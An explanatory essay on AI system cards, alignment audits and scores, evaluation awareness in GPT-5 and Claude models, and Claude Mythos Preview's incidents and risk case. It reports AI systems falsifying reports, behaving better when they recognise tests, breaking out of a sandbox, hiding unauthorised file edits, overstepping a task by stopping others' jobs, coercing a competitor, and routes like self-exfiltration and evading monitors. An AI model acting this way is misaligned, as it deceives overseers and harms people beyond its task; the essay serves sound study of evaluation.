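# How AI developers report alignment in system cards, and how the scores relate to model capability

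## What system cards report as alignment and how the scores are made

A system card is a document that an AI developer publishes with a new model to report tests of the model's capabilities, safety and behaviour. The models are large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Many now also work as agents that write and run code, operate computers and carry on for hours with little supervision. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all publish system cards. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the Norwegian research centre Simula, compares several system cards and describes them as technical reports on how AI systems are developed, evaluated and deployed.

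The alignment assessment in a system card covers whether the model behaves as its developer intends, without deceiving people, sabotaging work or taking unauthorised actions. Developers often summarise it with a ranking. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, which was released in July, describes the model as "our most aligned model to date" on the company's main alignment test. Two months later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) ranked a newer model first. Such rankings encourage people to trust the newer model more. That model is usually also more capable, and users tend to give it more access to their computers and accounts. Whether the ranking supports the extra trust depends on how the developer produced it.

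### What an alignment assessment contains

The Opus 5 card is more than 190 pages long, and the alignment assessment takes up about forty of them. The rest covers topics such as help with biological weapons, hacking ability, responses to harmful requests, and benchmarks in coding and science. In the alignment assessment, Anthropic looked for hidden goals, willingness to knowingly cooperate with misuse, reasoning that does not match the final answer, flattery, and attempts to undermine safeguards or conceal abilities.

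Some of the evidence came from employees and outside users, who tried early versions and reported what they noticed. Automated monitors scanned the company's internal traffic and found attempts to get around safety filters or network restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the model's responses. In one of the rarer cases, an early version lost its login to a service and tried to get back in by guessing common passwords. Other AI models summarised about 1.5 million training episodes. Researchers also used tools that translate a model's internal activity into short text. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran its own tests for sabotage of AI safety research.

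A system card gives only part of a developer's judgement of danger. Anthropic also publishes risk reports, which cover all its models at once and weigh capabilities, routes to harm and precautions together, and each new card explains how the new model changes that picture. Alignment risk, the estimated chance of serious harm from a model's own misaligned actions, therefore differs from an alignment score. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 rates this risk "low", up from "very low" in the Opus 5 card, even though Opus 5.5 has the best alignment scores so far.

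### Propensity, capability and affordances

A clerk who has worked in the same office for ten years and never stolen from the safe may be honest, or may never have held the keys and have no idea how to open a safe without them. Both explanations fit the record equally well, but they lead to very different predictions about what the clerk will do when the manager hands over the keys.

Researchers have separate terms for the things this record mixes together. Propensity is how often someone does something when able to. Capability is what they can do when they try, such as cracking the lock. Affordances are what the setting gives them, such as the keys or an hour alone in the building. For an AI model, the affordances are its tools, permissions, time and network access.

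A test of a model yields a record much like the clerk's. Let *r* be the share of test sessions in which the model misbehaves, *q* the share in which it is able to, given its capability and its affordances, and *p* its propensity. Then

r = q × p

and a low *r* can come from either factor. With invented numbers: a model that misbehaves half the time when it can, but can do so in only 2% of sessions, has a rate of 1%. A model that misbehaves 5% of the time when it can, and can do so in 40% of sessions, has a rate of 2%. The second model looks twice as bad, although its propensity is a tenth of the first one's.

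Testers can reduce this problem by counting attempts as well as successes. An early version of Opus 5 tried to reach the web from a sandbox (a sealed-off computer) with a trick that had worked for an earlier model elsewhere. The request failed because this sandbox did not have the weakness, but Anthropic still recorded the attempt. Counting attempts does not help when a model is too weak to notice that there is anything to attempt. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, gives an example. In the summer of 2026, the company found that some of its training exercises in operating a computer rewarded cheating. It had checked the exercises before using them, but the check came back clean because it relied on older models that were not able to find some of the loopholes.

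A weaker model can be judged safer even if it is more willing to comply with harmful requests. When a safety filter flags a request to Opus 5, an older and weaker model, Opus 4.8, may answer instead. Anthropic ran its alignment test on this combination and got slightly worse scores on several measures than for Opus 5 alone, because Opus 4.8 is somewhat more willing to go along with bad requests. The company still judged the combination safer because Opus 4.8 can give less help to someone who wants to do harm. At such low levels, the scores mostly reflect willingness, which is only part of what determines the damage.

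### How an automated behavioural audit works

Anthropic's "most aligned" ranking is based mainly on an automated behavioural audit, in which one AI model stages scenarios for the model being tested and an AI judge grades the transcripts. The figures below come from the Opus 5 card and are for the July 2026 version of the audit.

The audit starts from a list of about 1,600 scenario descriptions, most written by hand. Some describe a user who wants help with something harmful. Others give the model an opening to misbehave on its own initiative, with high or low stakes. Still others involve routine work or odd situations meant to bring out surprising behaviour. A group of 163 begins with real sessions that an automated screening had picked out as especially good opportunities to subvert Anthropic and its safety work.

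A second AI model, the investigator, then turns a description into a situation. It writes the standing instructions that the tested model receives and plays the user. It can also invent tools and make up their results when the tested model uses them. If a conversation is unproductive, the investigator can rewind it or start again. It can also insert turns that the tested model never wrote, to see whether the model continues in the same way. In some sessions the tools are real and run on sandboxed computers, sometimes with copies of Anthropic's code. One session can contain dozens of conversations. Anthropic ran each scenario twice, for about 3,200 sessions per model.

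Next, the judge reads each session and grades it on several dozen dimensions, using scales that go up to 10. The dimensions include helping with fraud, flattery, reckless use of tools and false claims to have finished a task. The judge applies nearly all of them to every session, so a conversation about personal finances also gets a grade for harmful sexual content. This pulls many averages towards the bottom of the scale. Anthropic therefore warns that the absolute values are hard to interpret and depend on the mix of scenarios, and that the scores are useful mainly for comparing models.

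"Misaligned behavior" is the broadest of these dimensions. The judge grades it directly as a catch-all, covering both cooperation with misuse and harmful actions that the model takes unprompted. The published number is the mean of these grades over all the sessions, with a 95% confidence interval. This mean combines how often a model misbehaves with how badly. For example, a model that gets nine grades of 1 and one grade of 9 over ten sessions has a mean of 1.8, and so does a model that gets eight grades of 2 and two of 1, though most people would worry more about the first model.

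The judge in July was Claude Mythos 5, which was also one of the models in the comparison. A judge might favour models from its own family, and Anthropic tests for this by telling a model that Claude wrote the transcript it is grading. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 then grades slightly more leniently, and that it is the first model since Opus 4.7 to do so, which would mean that Mythos 5 does not have this bias. The test would not detect cases where a Claude judge misses a problem that a Claude model fails to avoid.

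### From grades to a ranking

Since the overall figure is an average over sessions, the arithmetic behind it is simple. Sort the sessions into types of test situation and number the types *i* = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Let *r*ᵢ be the misbehaviour rate in situation *i*, and *w*ᵢ the weight of that situation, meaning its share of all the sessions. The score is then

S = Σ wᵢ rᵢ

where the weights add up to 1 and a lower *S* is better. (Anthropic's figure has a mean grade in the place of each rate, but the formula is otherwise the same.) The rates belong to the model. The weights come from the developer, who sets them by deciding which scenarios to write and how often to run each one.

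Two models can swap places in a ranking when only the scoring weights change. Suppose an audit has two kinds of situation. In one, a user asks for help with something harmful. In the other, the model would have to bypass a restriction to finish its task. All the numbers here are invented.

| | Rate, harmful requests | Rate, blocked tasks | Score with weights 80% / 20% | Score with weights 40% / 60% |
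|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1% | 10% | 2.8% | 6.4% |
| Model B | 4% | 5% | 4.2% | 4.6% |

Model A is "more aligned" with the first set of weights and Model B is with the second, although neither model has changed. B moves ahead when the weight on harmful requests falls below 62.5%. If 1,280 of 1,600 scenarios were harmful requests, adding 500 scenarios about blocked tasks would put B ahead.

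A swap like this is possible only when each model does better in one of the situations. If A had the lower rate in both, no choice of weights could put B ahead. Actual results tend to be mixed. In the September card, Anthropic ranks Mythos 5.1 slightly behind Opus 5 on overall misaligned behaviour. Mythos 5.1 cooperates with misuse somewhat more readily and is quicker to accept claims of permission that it cannot verify, but it ignores explicit constraints less often and makes fewer false claims to have completed a task. These are grading dimensions, not types of situation, so the formula doesn't apply to them directly, but they suggest that a different mix of scenarios could narrow the gap or perhaps reverse it.

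The mix of scenarios changes from card to card. Between July and September 2026, the list grew from about 1,600 scenarios to about 2,100, and the number of sessions per model grew from about 3,200 to about 4,100. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic added longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios modelled on real incidents. Every model in a card is tested on the same list, so the ranking within a card is a like-for-like comparison, but comparing scores from different cards is not.

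A model's rate of misbehaviour can vary widely between situations. The September card allows a rough comparison for one kind of misbehaviour, the use of passwords and other credentials that the model should not have. An automated check never flagged Mythos 5.1 for this in a fixed set of older training exercises, and the rate across all its training exercises was 0.43%. In a test Anthropic built, the model had to get past a login screen without having been given a password. Mythos 5.1 tried to guess or find credentials every time, as did every other released Claude model in the comparison. The first two figures count only clear-cut cases, so they are not strictly comparable with the third, but the gap between zero and 100% is too wide for that difference in counting to be the main explanation.

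Some tests inherently favour cautious models. In one test from the Opus 5 system card, the model has to find out why a computing job is failing, and the right decision is always to leave the machines alone. The older Opus 4.7 scored better on it than Mythos 5. Anthropic attributes this to Opus 4.7 being more hesitant to act in general, rather than investigating more thoroughly.

A situation that nobody thought to include has a weight of zero, so a model's rate of misbehaviour there doesn't affect its score. Anthropic lists several areas that its audit covers thinly, including very long tasks, work alongside other AI agents, and tasks that the model cannot complete without breaking out of its sandbox. Most sessions are in English, so misbehaviour that occurs more readily in other languages has little effect on the score. The company also acknowledges that external evaluators, not its internal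 tests, caught the recent incidents in which its models went beyond their test environments.

The weights also do not match ordinary use. Anthropic picks scenarios because they are revealing or dangerous, which is sensible for finding problems, but it means *S* does not estimate how often users will run into misbehaviour. That estimate would need weights taken from real use. Deployment simulation, in which a developer re-runs past real tasks with a new model, is an attempt to get them.

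### Two readings of "more aligned"

The claim that a model is more aligned than its predecessors can be read narrowly or broadly. The narrow reading is that the model misbehaved less in the situations the audit tested, given the audit's weights and affordances. A well-run audit supports this reading more or less directly. The broad reading is that the model has a disposition to behave well that holds as its capability and options grow. This is the reading that matters to someone deciding whether to give the model control, but it depends on situations the audit gave zero weight and on how *p* changes as *q* rises.

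A good score is some evidence for the broad reading. The audit covers a wide range of situations, and Anthropic tries to keep its test scenarios separate from the ones it trains on, so a model cannot do well just by learning the right response to each case. If good behaviour carries over from training to 1,600 unfamiliar scenarios, it may well carry over to others.

There are also reasons to doubt that it carries over far enough. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that relevant capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale. In the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic rated its best-aligned model at the time, the company warned that its current methods could easily prove inadequate for significantly more advanced systems. A model may also behave well because it recognises a test, and cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should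 measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company offers little or no estimate of how much this changes its latest model's behaviour.

If the broad reading is right, a model with a better score should also misbehave less when given a tool, a network connection or a kind of task that the audit did not include. If only the narrow reading is right, the model's lead may shrink or disappear in those situations, and a more capable model could misbehave more than the predecessor it outscored.

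## GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5: less misbehaviour from models that recognise tests

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 the following month. Both models misbehaved much less in alignment tests than the models they replaced. Their output also sometimes included unprompted remarks that the situation looked like a test. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's recognition that it is probably being tested.

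After these releases, a falling misbehaviour rate had two plausible explanations. The newer model may be more inclined to behave well in general, in which case users should see the improvement too. Or it may be better at recognising tests and behave well mainly when it does, in which case users would see little of the improvement.

Both can be true at once. Suppose a model recognises a test in a share *a* of sessions. It misbehaves at the rate *p*ₜ when it thinks it is in a test and at the rate *p*ᵤ when it suspects nothing. Its measured rate is then

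r = a × pₜ + (1 − a) × pᵤ

Suppose, using invented numbers, that two models each misbehave in 1% of the sessions they recognise as tests and in 10% of all other sessions. The older model recognises 20% of tests, so its measured rate of misbehaviour is 8.2%. The newer one recognises 70%, so its measured rate is 3.7%. The newer model's rate is less than half the older one's, but both misbehave in 10% of sessions in real work, which neither mistakes for a test.

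### GPT-5

Before releasing GPT-5, OpenAI gave the reasoning version to Apollo Research, an independent organisation that tests models for deception. In its tests, Apollo gives a model a goal and a chance to pursue it dishonestly. In one test, the model takes measurements and reports them to an auditor, and an honest report could lead regulators to shut the company down.

Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports how often models took covert actions, such as falsifying a measurement or secretly using a forbidden tool, across 24 test environments. GPT-5's average rate was 2.46%, about half the 5.12% of o3, OpenAI's previous reasoning model. A "helpful-only" variant of GPT-5, without the usual safety training, reached 28.36%, so the released model's low rate was not due to an inability to deceive.

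GPT-5 did worse than o3 in the auditor test, where o3 almost never reported a false value. GPT-5 did so 3% of the time with a mildly worded goal, and 21% of the time when the instructions said that nothing else mattered. An average with more weight on this environment would have favoured o3.

Apollo also used an AI grader to read GPT-5's reasoning, the text it writes before it acts. In 48% of samples, GPT-5 reasoned about how someone would grade the task or which behaviours would earn a reward. In 14%, it specifically recognised that the scenario was testing its honesty or ethics.

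Apollo at first thought that recognising tests made GPT-5 more honest. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reported that awareness of being tested was less common in transcripts with covert actions than in the rest, and called this "some correlational evidence" that the model partly adapts its behaviour to whether it thinks it is being tested. Apollo later withdrew that interpretation because the correlation came from differences between environments.

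An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose Apollo runs 1,000 samples in each of two environments. In an obvious moral dilemma, the model recognises the test 40% of the time, and it misbehaves 1% of the time whether or not it recognises the test. In a coding task, it recognises the test 2% of the time, and it misbehaves 20% of the time whether or not it does so. When the samples are pooled, the model misbehaves in 8 of the 420 where it recognised the test (1.9%) and in 202 of the 1,580 where it did not (12.8%). Awareness appears to cut misbehaviour to less than a sixth, although it has no effect in either environment.

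GPT-5's results included a coding environment much like this one, where the tasks were impossible and the model rarely suspected an alignment test. GPT-5 took a covert action in 57% of those samples under Apollo's original definition, but in 2.1% under a stricter one. The stricter definition weakened the overall correlation between recognising a test and acting covertly, leaving it tiny (r = −0.051 over 3,110 samples), and most environments showed no significant relationship. In the one clear exception, GPT-5 was *more* likely to act covertly in samples where it recognised the test (r = 0.271). Apollo noted that it also reasoned much more deeply about the ethical conflict in those samples.

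Awareness may still have had an effect. Each environment has roughly 130 samples on average, so at these rates a typical environment has only three or four covert actions, too few to detect anything but a very strong relationship. The grader also counts only awareness that the model puts into words. Apollo says it cannot rule out that GPT-5 behaves better in its tests than elsewhere.

Still, stated awareness is unlikely to account for most of the improvement over o3. GPT-5 recognised an alignment test in 14.4% of all samples and in 7.2% of those with covert actions, which implies that it acted covertly in about 2.7% of the samples where it did not recognise a test. If it had never recognised a test, it would have matched o3's overall rate only by acting covertly in about 20% of that 14.4% of samples. That is possible, but it is more than seven times the rate in the other samples.

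OpenAI also looked for deception outside the tests, running a monitor over both models' reasoning in a large set of conversations representative of real use. The monitor flagged deception in about 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of GPT-5's. Ordinary requests give a model little reason to suspect a test, so the lower rate suggests a real change in disposition. However, OpenAI had trained GPT-5 specifically to admit when it could not complete a task, and hiding such a failure differs from falsifying safety records to save a company.

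### Claude Sonnet 4.5

In the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic reports that the model's score for misaligned behaviour in the automated audit was less than half that of Claude Sonnet 4, the company's previous best-scoring model. In about 13% of the audit transcripts, Sonnet 4.5 refused or objected because something looked like a test or a trick. In separate tests by the UK AI Security Institute, it mentioned being in an evaluation 16.6% of the time, compared with 3.5% for Sonnet 4.

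Apollo also tested an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found no strategic deception, while comparison models had deception rates of up to 12% on some tasks. But the early version referred unambiguously to being tested 58% of the time, against 22% for Claude Opus 4.1. Apollo could not rule out that this awareness at least partly explained the low deception rate.

Anthropic first tried to make the audit harder to recognise as a test. A separate Claude model checked each message before it reached Sonnet 4.5 and rejected those with obviously unrealistic elements. Awareness of being tested fell by about 25%, and misaligned behaviour rose by about 5%. If the effect is proportional, removing all awareness would raise misaligned behaviour by about a fifth, which is much less than the difference between Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4. This extrapolation is uncertain because the filter mainly caught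 the most blatant cases, and subtler tests may affect behaviour differently.

### Suppressing the recognition of tests

Anthropic then used activation steering, a technique that changes a model's internal representations as it runs. A language model represents what it reads as long lists of numbers, and some directions in the space of those numbers correspond to concepts. Researchers can weaken a concept by shifting the numbers in the opposite direction.

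The researchers chose 14 directions that seemed related to recognising tests. Ten were features, recurring patterns that an automated method finds in the model's activity, with labels such as "fake or suspicious content" and "living in a simulation or dream". Four of those features had become more active on alignment tests during training. The researchers made the remaining four directions from pairs of prompts. For example, they subtracted the model's activity on "The following is a real scenario" from its activity on "The following is a fictional scenario".

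They then suppressed these directions and ran the model on 100 "honeypots", scenarios that tempt it to do something unethical, often in its own interest. With no intervention, Sonnet 4.5 called the situation a test more than 80% of the time and never misbehaved. Suppressing any of the directions made such remarks less common. The misbehaviour rate stayed at zero for some directions and rose to between 1% and 5% for most of the others. The highest rate was 8–9%.

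As a control, the researchers suppressed ten random features with the same strength. Awareness fell by less, and the model still never misbehaved. This makes it unlikely that any strong enough disturbance would have had the same effect. They also repeated the experiment on two other sets of scenarios:

| Scenarios | Sonnet 4.5 calls it a test | Misbehaviour, no intervention | Highest misbehaviour with a direction suppressed |
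|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots | over 80% | 0% | 8–9% |
| Research sabotage | 100% | 0% | a few per cent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% of the honeypots and more than 40% of the sabotage scenarios. A version of Sonnet 4.5 from partway through training was more sensitive to the intervention, and on the honeypots it sometimes misbehaved more than Sonnet 4.

In one honeypot, the model plays an assistant that has been sharing a company's proprietary techniques with students. A compliance scan is about to expose this, but the model could delete the files unnoticed during a maintenance window. Sonnet 4.5 normally refuses to do so, without mentioning a test. When Anthropic suppressed one of the testing-related directions, the model did its routine tasks and then deleted the files. This suggests that the model may recognise tests without saying so, and that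 this may affect its behaviour. But it also skipped the deliberation that usually precedes misbehaviour in these scenarios, and Anthropic acknowledges that the intervention may simply have impaired its reasoning.

The experiment supports the claim that recognising tests contributed to the perfect score on the honeypots. It does not measure how often Sonnet 4.5 would misbehave in a similar real situation. The researchers tuned the strength of the intervention by hand to get the largest effect without garbling the output, and 8–9% is the highest of 14 results. The directions could also represent other concepts. A model that is worse at noticing "fake or suspicious content" might also be easier to draw into a real fraud, for reasons unrelated to tests. The controls are weaker for the four directions made from prompt pairs, because their strengths were not matched to those of the random features.

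Another limit is that removing a model's suspicion that it is being tested does not make it believe the situation is real. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quoted in *Anthropic's evaluation of Claude Sonnet 4.5*, points out that a model that is unaware of a test or unsure about it is very different from one that is confident nobody is testing it, and that this confidence is very hard to produce.

Commentators disagreed about how much of Sonnet 4.5's improvement came from recognising tests. Alexa Pan, writing on the Alignment Forum, argues that this awareness seems to have made the model look meaningfully better in alignment tests. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Sonnet 4.5: System Card and Alignment*, thinks this is not the main explanation. He notes that the model also improved in situations that could easily occur in real use, where it had no way to know it was in a test.

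The honeypot results support Pan's view, since Sonnet 4.5's highest misbehaviour rate with test recognition suppressed differed from Sonnet 4's rate by only two or three prompts out of 100. Mowshowitz's view fits the sabotage results better. Sonnet 4.5 identified every sabotage scenario as a test, but it still misbehaved far less than Sonnet 4 when that recognition was weakened. Sonnet 4.5 was probably better aligned than Sonnet 4, but by less than the raw scores suggest.

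Anthropic was more cautious with its next model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and chose not to publish full results for the blackmail, murder and financial-crime scenarios because the model so often recognised them as tests. Anthropic repeated the suppression experiment for Claude Opus 4.5.

### Recognition as a capability

Recognising a test takes skill, because a model has to notice signs such as an overly convenient email or a simulated user who changes their mind unnaturally. Knowing what published tests look like also helps. GPT-5 once correctly named the exact challenge that METR, a research nonprofit, had set it. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, treat telling tests from real use as a capability. They found that simple classifiers could use a model's internal activity to separate real test prompts from real user prompts.

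Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found the same kind of internal distinction in six openly available models. In the two models whose training stages they could compare, the distinction was present before any training as an assistant and became clearer after developers fine-tuned the models on example answers.

Models can also get better at recognising tests from one release to the next while mentioning them less often. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from the UK AI Security Institute for two successive Claude models. When asked after a session whether it had been a test, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of the tests and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. But the share of sessions in which the model raised this unprompted fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. A developer that tracked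 only unprompted remarks would have concluded that test recognition was declining.

An alignment score can therefore improve with capability while a model's values stay fixed. In the formula, *a* rises and both propensities stay the same. This can happen without the model planning to deceive its testers. Anthropic suggests that recognising a test might remind a model of its ethical principles. A model can also mistake a real system for a simulation, as Claude Mythos 5 later did.

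### Whether recognition changes conduct

A rise in *a* lowers the score only if *pₜ* is lower than *pᵤ*. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) stresses the difference between recognising a test and being inclined to act on that recognition. It cites a study of 25 models in which only five had a compliance gap of more than 1%. The compliance gap is the difference between how readily a model follows requests when it thinks someone is observing it and when it doesn't.

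Researchers have tested the effect by editing a model's written reasoning and letting it continue from there. According to *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk by Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo, removing statements of test awareness led to more covert misbehaviour, and inserting them led to less. However, Donnelly and colleagues report that another group found at most small effects from the same kind of edit in openly available reasoning models. According to Ram Bharadwaj's summary, a study by the company Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute found that newer open models state their awareness more often and that this inflates their measured safety.

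Edits to the written reasoning may miss part of the effect. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams studied models deliberately trained to write code differently in tests. After they removed every detectable mention of a test from the reasoning, a difference of 7 percentage points remained in one model and 65 in another. A lack of correlation with *stated* awareness, as in most of Apollo's GPT-5 environments, is therefore weak evidence that recognising a test does not matter.

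The effect seems to depend on the model and the scenario, so developers have to measure it again for each release. In its June 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports much more stated awareness of being tested than in earlier models, but only modest effects on behaviour so far.

Testers have since made their scenarios more realistic. Anthropic's current audit uses real sessions and tools, and the UK AI Security Institute has coding tests that the models it tried could not reliably tell from real use. *Propensity Inference* (2026) found that extra background detail helped only modestly, and *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that how plausible the task was mattered more than how realistic the surrounding scenario was.

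## Claude Mythos Preview: rated best aligned and most risky

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. In the system card, the company describes the model as its best aligned by a significant margin, on nearly every measure it has. In the same paragraph, Anthropic says the model probably poses a greater alignment-related risk than any it had released before.

The first statement is about alignment scores, while the second is about alignment risk, which also depends on what a model can do and what people let it do. Mythos Preview was much more capable than its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6. It scored 83% on CyberGym, a benchmark that tests whether models can reproduce known security flaws in open-source software, compared with 67% for Opus 4.6. It was also the first model to complete an outside tester's simulated attack on a corporate network, which would take an expert more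 than ten hours. Largely because of these hacking skills, Anthropic did not release the model to the public and offered it only to selected partners for defensive security work.

### How the scores changed

The April version of the automated behavioural audit had about 1,150 scenarios. Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview each served as investigator and judge for every scenario, so each tested model went through about 2,300 sessions. The choice of investigator and judge did not change the overall trends. Anthropic also tested particular behaviours separately and commissioned external tests.

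| Measure | Mythos Preview compared with Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Success of attempts to misuse the model | Down by more than half |
| Deception on the model's own initiative | Down by more than half |
| Reckless use of tools | Down |
| Cheating on impossible coding tasks | Slightly down |
| Unprompted remarks about tests | Up by about 30% |
| Continuing sabotage that is already under way | More than doubled |
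| Completing a secret side task unnoticed, when told to | 4–5%, up from 0–3% |

Anthropic built a new test of reckless action for this release. The test puts the model partway through a difficult task, short of time and unable to ask anyone for guidance. Mythos Preview took a destructive action in 0.3% of trials, the lowest rate of any model compared.

It did less well in a business simulation by Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents. The competing models were told that only the most profitable would keep running after a year. An early version of Mythos Preview made a competitor dependent on it for supplies, then threatened to cut off those supplies to dictate the competitor's prices. Neither Opus 4.6 nor Claude Sonnet 4.6 did anything similar.

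The "best aligned" rating is also relative to models that had visible problems. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, Ryan Greenblatt, who was mostly working with Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, describes AI systems making up nonsensical excuses for stopping before finishing a task.

### Incidents inside Anthropic

Anthropic gave its staff an early version of the model on 24 February and let it work as an agent on the company's systems. The company then observed a few dozen significant incidents. In one, a researcher asked the model to stop a single evaluation job, and it stopped everyone's similar jobs, despite specific warnings to be careful. In another, it found a way to edit files it had no permission to change, then made sure the edits would not appear in the change history.

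In a third incident, during a test, a simulated user asked the model to break out of a sandbox and send a message to the researcher in charge. It did so, and the researcher learned of its success from an unexpected email. The model had also posted details of its method on several obscure public websites without being asked.

Such behaviour was rare. Anthropic's monitors found attempts to get around restrictions in less than 0.01% of responses and clear dishonesty in less than 0.0002%. But the company did not know how serious the problem was when it gave staff access. Its audit does not imitate well the long sessions on networked computers where these failures occurred, so the situations that mattered most had a weight close to zero in the scoring formula. A new 24-hour review, held before staff could use the model as an agent, also missed the worst behaviour.

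Anthropic then added training exercises that penalise destructive workarounds and attempts to gain extra permissions. It says the most severe incidents all came from earlier versions, but that the final version still takes reckless shortcuts when less is at stake.

Anthropic is fairly confident that the model was trying to finish its assigned tasks by unacceptable means and had no hidden goal. Transformer objected in *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* that explainable misbehaviour is hard to tell apart from real misalignment. Anthropic's tools for reading the model's internal activity cannot settle this. They found patterns associated with concealment and strategic manipulation during some incidents, which indicates that the model recognised its behaviour as deceptive but does not reveal its ultimate goal.

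Even the early versions did better than Opus 4.6 on tests that separate a model's choices from its abilities. Anthropic therefore attributes the added risk to greater capability and new uses, not to worse alignment. But elsewhere in the card, it attributes the rise in incidents partly to "incrementally worse behavior" in the early versions. If that means worse than Opus 4.6, the tests missed a real difference.

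### The mountain guide

Anthropic explains how a better-aligned model can be riskier by comparing the model to an experienced mountain guide. Experienced guides are more careful than novices, but clients hire them for harder climbs, and they can take clients to more remote and dangerous places. This added danger can outweigh the benefit of their being more careful.

Greater capability makes a model riskier. A more capable model can do more damage when it acts badly, especially if it is good at hacking. It often solves problems in ways that ordinary users find hard to follow, so they are less likely to notice when something goes wrong. People also give it more access and check on it less often, because it usually does well.

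A formula makes the comparison more precise. Let *N* be the number of tasks that people give a model and *f*ᵢ the frequency with which situation *i* arises in a task. Let *r*ᵢ be the model's misbehaviour rate in that situation, and *d*ᵢ the average damage when it misbehaves. The expected harm is then

H = N × Σ fᵢ rᵢ dᵢ

The alignment score, S = Σ wᵢ rᵢ, uses the same rates but weights them by values the developer chose instead of by frequency in actual use. The score leaves out the number of tasks, and it reflects damage only to the extent that the judge grades more serious behaviour more harshly.

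Suppose a company gives an older model 1,000 autonomous tasks a month (all numbers here are invented). The model misbehaves in 1% of them, and each failure costs $1,000 to repair, so the expected monthly cost is $10,000. A newer model misbehaves in only 0.5% of tasks, but the company trusts it with 4,000 tasks a month, and each failure costs $3,000 because the model works on more important systems. The expected monthly cost is now 4,000 × 0.5% × $3,000 = $60,000, six times as much. The newer model would have to misbehave in only about 0.08% of tasks, a twelfth of the older model's rate, to keep the cost at $10,000.

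A company that kept to 1,000 tasks might not be safer either. Its expected cost would rise to $15,000 if the damage per failure still tripled.

Harder work also changes how often risky situations arise. In the next example, also invented, the newer model misbehaves half as often as the older one in both kinds of task:

| | Older model: share of tasks | Older model: misbehaviour rate | Newer model: share of tasks | Newer model: misbehaviour rate |
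|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine tasks | 95% | 0.1% | 60% | 0.05% |
| Tasks blocked by a restriction | 5% | 2% | 40% | 1% |
| All tasks | 100% | 0.195% | 100% | 0.43% |

The newer model's overall rate of misbehavior is more than twice the older model's, because people give it far more of the tasks in which it is likely to misbehave. Something similar may have happened at Anthropic, where incidents became more common while audit scores for reckless tool use improved.

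The formula can also only include situations that someone has thought of. A new ability can create situations that hardly arose for earlier models, and nobody knows how often a model will misbehave in them. For example, Opus 4.6 produced working attacks from a set of flaws in the Firefox browser only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview could do so reliably. A model's behaviour after breaking into a system matters little if it almost never gets in, but once a newer model can get in regularly, that behaviour matters and its predecessor's record is little help in predicting it.

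### An objection to the comparison

Verma and Tkeshelashvili call the guide comparison faulty in *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* (2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. They argue that the comparison presents the risk as a matter of trust between two people, and as one that adventurous clients choose to take. They suggest comparing AI to the engine of a commercial aircraft, with the public as passengers.

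By the same arithmetic, an airline that halves its accident rate per flight and flies four times as often will have twice as many accidents. But the objection is right that the people harmed may not be the ones who chose the risk, a point missing from the guide comparison. The other researchers whose jobs the early version stopped, for example, had not asked it to do anything.

Verma and Tkeshelashvili also conclude that testing before release cannot be the main way to control such models. They want more emphasis on gradual release, live monitoring, incident handling and repeated decisions about whether to keep a model in use. Anthropic's experience supports their conclusion, since the most worrying behaviour appeared only after staff had started using the model.

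### The case for "very low" risk

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published with the system card and revised on 10 April, rates the risk from Mythos Preview's misaligned actions as "very low, but higher than for previous models". Anthropic has since raised its rating to "low" for later models.

The rating mainly concerns the risk that a model with extensive access inside a powerful organisation will use it in ways that make a later catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic's example is a rise of at least half in the probability of a global catastrophe. The rating excludes honest mistakes and deliberate misuse by people, so a model could cause many damaging incidents like the cancelled jobs and still have a "very low" rating.

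Anthropic considers six routes to such harm:

- doing poor work on safety research across the board
- sabotaging selected safety experiments
- hiding weaknesses in code for future models to exploit
- corrupting the training data of future models
- copying itself to an outside computer
- running an unmonitored copy of itself inside the company

Each route requires the model to try it and succeed, so Anthropic assesses separately whether the model would try and whether it would succeed. Anthropic does not rely on restricted access to rule out any route, because Mythos Preview has the opportunity to take most of the actions involved.

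The argument has four main steps:

| Step | What it mainly rests on |
|---|---|
| Training probably did not give the model hidden harmful goals | Observed conduct of earlier models, and of this one during training |
| Tests and internal use revealed no such goals | Observed conduct |
| The model is probably not hiding such goals | Limited ability to keep secrets and to reason without writing its reasoning down |
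| Monitors would catch most kinds of attempt | Tests of the monitors, and the model's limited ability to evade them |

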